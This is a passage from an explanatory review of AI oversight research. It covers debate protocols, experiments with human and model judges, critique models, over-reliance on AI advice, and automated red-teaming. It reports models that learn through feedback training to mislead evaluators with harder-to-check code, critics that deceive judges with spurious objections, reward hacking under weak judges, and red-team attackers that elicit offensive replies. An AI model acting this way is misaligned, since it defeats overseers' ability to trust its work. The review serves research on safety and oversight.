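3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim down in turn.
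4. At the last level, the judge rules on what remains. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, in proportion to its size, and loses if she was wrong. She can also earn smaller amounts earlier, when Bob's probabilities for a claim and its parts don't fit together.

Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so she gains nothing on average. Because Alice has hidden the flaw from herself as well as from Bob, she has no profitable bet.

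An honest Alice needs an argument that small errors do not overturn. Suppose each subclaim has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being judged wrongly. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies favour. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study gives at most a 20% chance of a wrong conclusion. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to hold has a $\rho$ of 100, so with a 5% chance of error in each step, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

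Stability also affects how much computation Bob needs. If Alice can answer the subclaims and her argument is $\rho$-stable at each of $d$ levels, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If she always lies, Bob can keep her average reward below any small amount $\eta$, but the bound on his computation grows as $1/\eta^2$. To separate liars from honest provers, $\eta$ has to be below the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. With five levels, that guaranteed reward is 1/64 if $\rho$ is 2 and one in a million if $\rho$ is 10.

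A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. Barnes had already raised a different objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an informal account of the first version. In her view, the protocol does not solve the original examples, because it rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate. This rule defeats false claims that rely on such arguments, but also true claims that have no more stable argument to support them. Nobody knows how many important questions have true answers that can only be supported by unstable arguments.

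In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate in this way about long reading passages. The provers' subclaims drifted away from the original question, their rewards stayed mostly near or below zero, and the estimators did not reliably improve. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works, but such small models may have lacked the ability. Because the models never learned to play the game, the experiment did not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

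### Experiments with a text hidden from the judge

Most early experiments imitated a judge who knows less than the debaters by letting only the debaters read a passage. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assigned the adviser a wrong answer half the time.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, measured how often human judges chose the right one of two answers.

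| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI models | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped when people argued but not when 2023 models did. The judges rated those models much worse than people at engaging with an opponent's points. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many mistakes in the human consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

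A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between models did help. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that stronger consultants reduced it because judges agreed with them more often. Persuasive skill can therefore mislead a judge unless an equally skilled opponent argues back.

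These results exaggerate how much debate helps someone check an ordinary answer. A debater who can quote a hidden passage gives the judge evidence they could not otherwise get, and debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Consultancy is also easy to beat when half the advisers have to defend something false.

### Experiments with debaters who are only more capable

Someone reviewing code or a proof can usually see all of it and lacks only the skill to judge it. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested debate under these conditions on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the study found weak effects or none.

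That paper's experiments help to explain when debate works. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate improved the judges' scores in three of five pairings of models, compared with judging after hearing only the proposer, and made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the share of right answers it rejected changed little. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

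Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. On tasks like these, most of debate's benefit comes from a single critique, which takes much less compute than a full exchange.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known technologies, such as "mirror life", and had no text that was hidden from the participants. Each of the 507 participants took part in one arrangement, such as debate or consultancy, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy under consultancy hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

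Part of this gain may be unrelated to the quality of the arguments. The people who read debates began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them unsure would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. That would account for more than half of the improvement. Another group went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, which suggests a real benefit, but this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

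Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges that played the part of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Anyone using a model judge therefore has to test it on the kind of question it will decide.

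### Training against an opponent

The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, and a one-off test may miss its effects there. A model trained on a judge's approval can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model won more and more approval while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers.

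These gains depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, even when the solution was right, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words corrected this. Kenton and colleagues also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

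### Models that talk until they agree

Researchers also use "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often until they agree. There may be no separate judge, and no model has to defend a position. The final agreement may not confirm the answer, because some models may simply have adopted the others' answers.

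Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. They all agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right in 93% of cases. A majority vote is right 78% of the time. If two of the models adopt the third's answer during a discussion, all three always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

Carro and colleagues observed this kind of conformity. They formed panels of model judges, told some to hold a true general belief and others a false one, and let them discuss a debate they had all read. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

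When all seven judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6% of the time). In panels of different models, they abandoned wrong answers more often (27.8% versus 11.1%). Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of the uniform panels. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the different models alone. A model may also give up a belief assigned in its instructions more readily than one it learned in training.

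Voting avoids the pressure to conform. In panels of three copies of a model, a majority vote after the debate was right 53.8% of the time, while a forced consensus was right 44.0% of the time. Both figures are near 50% because the researchers set up half the panels so that most members held the false belief. Human groups gained nothing from discussion either. Their accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it. Someone who consults several models should therefore collect each model's verdict before it sees the others', and keep those first verdicts.

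A model's confidence would be useful if it showed which objections to take seriously. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini. One copy of the model argued for the strengths of a student's essay, and another, the auditor, challenged its reasoning. The researchers measured confidence by log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text it wrote. A different model rated the quality of the reasoning. The correlation between confidence and rated quality averaged 0.335 for the supporter and only 0.177 for the auditor.

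Even these figures are too favourable, because each averages the best results from many ways of summarising confidence. The same team's *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) reports matching results for each set of essays separately, so it adds detail but does not independently confirm the findings. Neither paper measured whether the auditor conformed or whether the final essay scores were right. Both suggest that confidence is a poor filter for criticism, at least for this model and task.

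### When both debaters hold the same false belief

Debate can expose a lie if the opponent knows the truth or can find it, but it may not expose a mistake that both debaters believe. Suppose that neither debater reviewing the faulty median function thinks of lists with an even number of items. If they can choose their positions, both call the code correct and there is nothing to debate. If the rules make Bob attack the code, he may claim that it fails on unsorted lists. Alice then shows that the code sorts them first, and the judge becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

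Assigning sides guarantees that one debater argues for the truth, but perhaps not well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) bases the finding in its title on debates about subjective questions. If that finding also holds for factual questions, then when both debaters believe the wrong answer, the one assigned to defend it would be more persuasive.

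Debate also exposes fewer errors when the two models miss some of the same ones. In the earlier example, where each model misses 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second model can expose about 40% of the errors the first one misses. It could expose more if the pressure to win makes it search harder than it would in an ordinary review.

Using very different models would reduce the overlap, but it conflicts with the theory. In the comments on the informal account, Irving explains that the prover-estimator protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows. A much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot answer. Two copies of one model meet that requirement, but they are the most likely to share a false belief. Models of similar ability from different developers are a reasonable compromise, although their mistakes still overlapped considerably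 in the experiments on shared errors.

Irving also acknowledges in the same discussion that if human judges are systematically biased, they could reach the wrong conclusion even after checking every branch of an argument, and that debate is only a faster way of doing that check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

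A debater that can run code relies less on either model's judgment. Bob could run the median function on a few hundred random lists and compare the results with Python's `statistics.median`. The results would soon differ on even-length lists, even if neither debater had predicted it.

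## Experiments with human reviewers who see a model's verdict

Outside experiments, review usually means one person reading an answer alongside a model's opinion and deciding whether to approve it, rather than a debate. The opinion may help the person notice a fault they would have missed, or persuade them to accept one they would have caught. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes in the same group of reviewers.

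### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's work on summaries in detail. Reviewers received a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a short summary of one aspect of it, and listed every fault they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries were written by the same model, by people trying to summarize accurately, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

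Unaided reviewers found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, and assisted reviewers with 78%. Some of the extra objections might have been false alarms prompted by the critiques. The sabotaged summaries help to test this, because their writers had recorded the hidden flaw and could judge the other objections too. Assisted reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided reviewers. The writers accepted 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections and 73% of the unaided reviewers'.

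The critiques therefore increased valid and invalid objections in about the same proportion. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the two acceptance rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The unaided rate may also be lower than careful readers would achieve, because reviewers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

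Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why in a critique. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink. A reviewer who gets a low score with no stated fault has nothing to check and can only trust or ignore the score.

### CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI trained a critic for code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built the training around planted errors:

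1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describes it as a code reviewer would. The contractor also checks that the current critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing which of them found the bug.
3. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
4. Further training adjusts the critic so that its critiques score highly with the reward model.

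Planting the bugs gave the contractors specific errors to look for. When they ranked critiques of code without planted bugs, they agreed with one another less often, and a critic trained only on those rankings performed much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helps train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each answer. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. The researchers attribute the contractors' worse results mainly to their shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries.

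The 63% figure measures which critique raters preferred, and that depends only partly on whether the critique found bugs. The natural errors were all mistakes that a person had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers, so the test could not include bugs that people always overlook.

Another experiment came closer to measuring what human reviewers miss. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When people re-rated such answers without critiques, they lowered the rating as much for only 6% of them. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and because the second reviewers had read its critique before deciding.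 Even so, the critic evidently led people to faults that the first reviewer had missed.

CriticGPT found more bugs when it made more claims, but it then also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this by having the critic write 28 candidate critiques of an answer and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ is a setting the user chooses. A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. No value of $\lambda$ gave the benefits of long critiques without their false alarms.

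People working with the critic did better than any setting of $\lambda$. They started from its comments, often deleting some and less often adding their own. Their critiques covered about as many serious problems as the critic's alone, and more than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, though more than people's. People contributed mostly by filtering out false alarms, which makes the critic's reports more usable but does little about bugs the critic misses.

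McAleese and colleagues did not know the best balance between real and invented bugs. One way to choose it is the formula that Trębacz and colleagues later applied to OpenAI's automated code reviewer.

### Answers trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the worry behind OpenAI's critique research, that models trained on human ratings would learn to write answers that only look good. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people, or a stand-in for people, rate highly.

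In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the story had three minutes to judge each argument. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after feedback training without knowing which were which.

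The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had been trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

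| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain the change, since evaluators spent the full three minutes on arguments from both before and after training, and slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

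The training misled people by making wrong programs harder to catch. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The median function from the opening example would do well under such a reward. If the two easiest tests both use lists with an odd number of items, the model gets no extra reward for handling even-length lists, and a human reviewer who thinks of the same tests will approve the code.

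In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found serious problems in the reading task. During training, the model received only the opening of each story, and in 86–88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could judge answers only by how the argument sounded, and training could reward only persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

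They then repaired this version of the task by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased, the opposite of the original pattern. When they left out part of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

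According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the limited information as deliberate and realistic, since human evaluators often can't check a long source either. But the 2024 paper does not mention it and presents the training as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model or the other reading model, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models still holds. But the reading experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary feedback training has this effect. The programming result is less affected, although the model received about a third of the problems in shortened form, and a tight limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code.

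A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme case of a judge that cannot work out the answer itself. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge is in a similar position and may rely on how convincing the answer sounds. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts, approval rose while accuracy fell.

### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

A model's help can mislead a reviewer even if nobody trained the model to persuade. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested which parts of the help do this. The researchers had people judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They also built a model that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and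 measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it.

The model was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of the human reviewers was right on 80.6%. But the human majority did better on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, getting 71.3% right compared with the model's 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of reviewers different parts of the model's output. The table shows individual reviewers' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, split by whether the model's verdict was right. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from working alone.

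| What the reviewer saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No clear change | No clear change |

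The fullest help benefited reviewers more than any other kind when the model was right, but it also did the most harm when the model was wrong. Stating the model's confidence did not protect them, even though it matched fairly well how often the model was right and the interface warned that a rating could be incorrect. Only the quotations helped when the model was right without hurting when it was wrong. When reviewers had the quotations and decided by majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%.

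A quotation gives the reviewer evidence to examine instead of a verdict to adopt, which is also why it helps to ask a critic for a counterexample rather than an opinion. But in a later round with the same pool of reviewers, the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made reviewers significantly less accurate than working alone. The reviewers had more practice by then, and their unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

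### Help that removes useful disagreement

Comparing models with answer keys shows little about how often people and models miss the same errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reliable reference answers. The tasks included spotting lies, unsafe plans and false statements. The researchers kept only datasets on which models scored below 70%, so that there would be errors to find.

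Groups of three people, using their most common answer, were right on 62.5% of the questions without help. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, so on these tasks a person was a more independent check on a model than another company's model was.

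The researchers tested two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet gave people up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without recommending one. In the second, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high, leaving people to complete and correct the rest. The last row below is calculated from the paper's figures with the formula for joint misses.

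| | Against Sonnet: unaided | Against Sonnet: with its help | Against Gemini: unaided | Against Gemini: with its help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right where the model is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The help hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. They were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions without help, and on about 7% with it. Their errors also became as closely correlated with Sonnet's as Gemini's errors were. Someone who used these assisted reviewers to check Sonnet would have lost most of the advantage of asking people.

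Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the lie-detection task, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose a candidate picked the right one, even though the screen didn't show which answer Sonnet preferred. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the people it helped mostly reviewed its answers.

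The results varied widely by task. Accuracy was more than 30 percentage points higher with either kind of help on a set of questions about bias and fairness, but 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates on a set of factual questions. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the help caused the differences. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants could not search the web but the versions used for the models' own scores could, so the advice people saw could differ from the answers they were compared with.

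A system that always chose correctly between the person's answer and Sonnet's would have been right 78.0% of the time, but it is difficult to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when the best selection rule for each was chosen in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Jain and colleagues' simple rule worked because people really were better than the model on the sentences where its confidence was low.

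### Labels that drift towards the model

When people's judgments become an answer key, the model's influence on them also distorts later measurements. In the experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, seeing GPT-4's suggestions first raised the annotators' overlap with them from 40% to 81–87%. A simple model of this shift assumes that annotators adopt the suggestion in a share $s$ of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. If unaided agreement is $a$, agreement after seeing the suggestion is

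$$a + s(1-a)$$

With $a$ at 40%, the observed overlap gives an $s$ of 68–78%. On this rough estimate, the annotators gave up about three quarters of their disagreements.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and annotators working unaided would label all 100 correctly. The model would score 70% against their labels. If the annotators instead see the model's answers first and accept half of its 30 errors, their labels will contain 15 mistakes copied from the model, and its score will rise to 85% although it has not improved.

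The same key also penalises better models. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly disagrees with the key on the 15 copied mistakes, so it too scores 85%. Other models gain only from errors they share with the first model. More annotators do not help if they all see the same suggestions, because their mistakes will fall on the same questions.

A team can measure the drift with little extra work by having some annotators label a random sample without suggestions. If the model scores much lower on that sample, the assisted labels are not a fair test of the model. They may still be useful for other purposes, and on a subjective task the suggested label may sometimes be as defensible as the one it replaced.

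### When the judge hears the reviewer's opinion

A person can also influence the model. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a supposed expert's opinion overturned up to 40% of a model judge's correct verdicts. Such influence can have a large effect on a pair of reviewers, because the errors it affects are the ones the second reviewer is there to catch.

Suppose a person and a judge each miss 20% of errors, independently. Together they miss 4%. Now suppose the person tells the judge that a faulty answer looks right, and the judge reverses 40% of its correct rejections as a result. The judge then catches 48% of the errors the person missed, instead of 80%. The pair now misses 10.4% of errors, nearly as many as two reviewers with the same individual miss rates whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. Two fifths of the benefit of asking the judge is lost, even though the judge is as capable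 as before.

A person and a model can reinforce each other's verdicts. For example, a person who leans towards accepting an answer says so, the model agrees, and the person becomes more confident and shows it in their next question. Collecting both verdicts before either side sees the other's prevents this. Shi and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgment before showing them a model's advice, but they did not test this.

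### Blind checks of a judge

Before relying on a model as a judge, researchers usually compare some of its verdicts with people's. The result depends heavily on whether the people can see the model's verdicts and on which answers the researchers sample.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a test of a chatbot for marketing analysis. A set of automatic checks, called the gate, passed or failed the chatbot's response to each test question. Two people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately accepted or rejected 60 of these responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had passed 40 of the 60 and failed 20.

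One person agreed with the gate on 66.7% of the responses, and the other person and the judge each agreed on 63.3%. Cohen's kappa was 0.17 for the first person, exactly 0 for the second and 0.13 for the judge. Much of this disagreement was inevitable because the gate failed responses for faults that are not visible in the text. Of the 20 it failed, 16 were too slow and four had technical faults such as taking the wrong route through the software. The judge also rejected nine responses that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

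The agreement rates also depend on the sample's unusually high share of failures. In ordinary test runs, the gate failed only about 2% of cases. The next table shows agreement recalculated at that rate. The counts for the two people follow from their agreement rates and kappas.

| Compared with the gate | Agreed on passed responses | Agreed on failed responses | Agreement in the sample | Agreement if 2% fail |
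|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 34 of 40 | 6 of 20 | 66.7% | 84% |
| Person 2 | 36 of 40 | 2 of 20 | 63.3% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 of 40 | 7 of 20 | 63.3% | 77% |

Person 2 rejected 10% of the responses the gate had passed and 10% of those it had failed, so Person 2's verdicts were unrelated to the gate's. On an ordinary batch the two would still agree 88% of the time, because both pass nearly everything.

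Suppose a person reads a judge's recorded verdicts and agrees with 96% of them. This does not show that the judge is better than Maiorano's gate, because the figures for the two measure different things. If the judge passed 96% of the answers, a person who approved every answer unread would reach the same agreement. Seeing the verdicts first may also have led the person to accept some they would not have reached alone. If they would have agreed with 80% without seeing the verdicts, adopting the judge's verdict in four fifths of the remaining cases is enough to produce 96%. Someone who reads a recorded verdict typically considers whether it is defensible, while someone working blind has to decide what the verdict should be.

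A blind design prevents copying, so any remaining agreement comes from separate judgments. It also shows how much people agree with each other. Maiorano's two evaluators agreed on 83.3% of the responses, but of the 14 that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only four. Because they agreed so little about what counts as a failure, no judge could have matched both of them closely. Like kappa, blind agreement can't reveal an error that everyone overlooks.

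A judge's average accuracy can also hide where it fails. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges most often favoured their own wrong answers on tasks they did badly. Suppose a judge assesses answers to 100 questions, and is right on 95% of the 80 it could have answered itself and 55% of the 20 it could not. Its overall accuracy is 87%, which looks acceptable, but its verdicts on the harder questions are barely better than chance. A validation should therefore report accuracy separately for the two groups.

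People who check recorded verdicts can do much better if they go back to the underlying work. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Brain Researcher, a system in which AI agents analyse brain scans and automated review decides which claims the results support. One claim was that schizophrenia patients differ from other people more in the connections between networks of brain regions than in the connections within them. After a server fault, a substitute agent took over the scoring and counted every statistically significant difference as support, including differences in the opposite direction. Nearly every version of the analysis then appeared to support the claim, and the automated review did not flag the error.

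A human reviewer found the mistake by inspecting the code, the outputs and a chart of results across all the versions. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the claim, and the answer depended entirely on how the researchers measured connectivity. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check that the direction of a result matches the hypothesis. Nothing in the recorded verdict alone showed the mistake, so a person asked only whether the verdict seemed reasonable could easily have agreed.

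A team can test whether a human reviewer is checking a model's verdicts or just approving them by planting false verdicts among the real ones. The team picks answers whose correct verdict is certain, records the opposite verdict, and counts how many the reviewer overturns. If a reviewer agrees with 96% of the real verdicts and overturns 18 of 20 false ones, the 96% is real evidence about the model's accuracy as a judge. If the reviewer overturns only 3, the 96% mostly reflects deference to the model.

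## Automated red-teaming by language models

An attacker model can send the target hundreds of thousands of requests and, unlike a critic, does not need an existing answer to work from. It can therefore trigger failures that no reviewer thought to look for. People cannot read that many replies, so another model usually judges which ones are failures, and any failure it misses is not counted.

### Getting one model to question another

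Testers originally wrote their trick questions by hand, which was slow and limited what they found. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search in three steps:

1. An attacker model writes a question.
2. The target answers it.
3. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, estimates the probability that the answer is offensive.

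The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was the same model with a different prompt, and the classifier was a much smaller version trained further on labelled conversations. Perez and colleagues warn that biases in training data limit both the attacker and the classifier. Because the models are so closely related, the classifier may well miss some kinds of offensive replies that the chatbot produces.

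The simplest attacker continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier marked as offensive. Only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves.

The researchers then had the attacker build on its successes. In one version, they put five of its earlier questions into its prompt as examples. They picked these at random, weighting each question by $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. In another version, they trained the attacker further on the successful questions, which worked about as well but produced less variety.

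Reinforcement learning gave the most effective attacker. In this kind of training, a model tries things and whatever earns a high reward becomes more likely. The reward here was $-\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.7 when the classifier is 50% sure that a reply is offensive and 4.6 when it is 99% sure. An attacker that chases this reward alone can end up writing gibberish or a single question over and over, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from natural text. In the notation of later work, training maximises

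$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for the target's reply $y$, $\pi$ gives the attacker's probability of writing each question, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the probabilities of the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the questions the attacker writes. If the attacker writes a question 100 times as often as the original model would have, the penalty for that question is $4.6\beta$.

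With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often answered offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the attacker kept generating versions of that question. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and effective as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot.

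The automated attackers and the human testers found some different failures. Of the 100 phrases most likely to mark a chatbot reply as offensive, 37 never appeared in the human testers' conversations. More than a third of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the automated attackers' questions.

Perez and colleagues also looked for failures that a simple program can detect. In 1,709 replies to the original 500,000 questions, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 replies contained one. Some were real suicide helplines given in the wrong context, and in one case the chatbot presented a hospital's number as its own. These counts are more reliable than the count of offensive replies because finding a copied passage doesn't require judging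 what is offensive.

### Many copies of one attack

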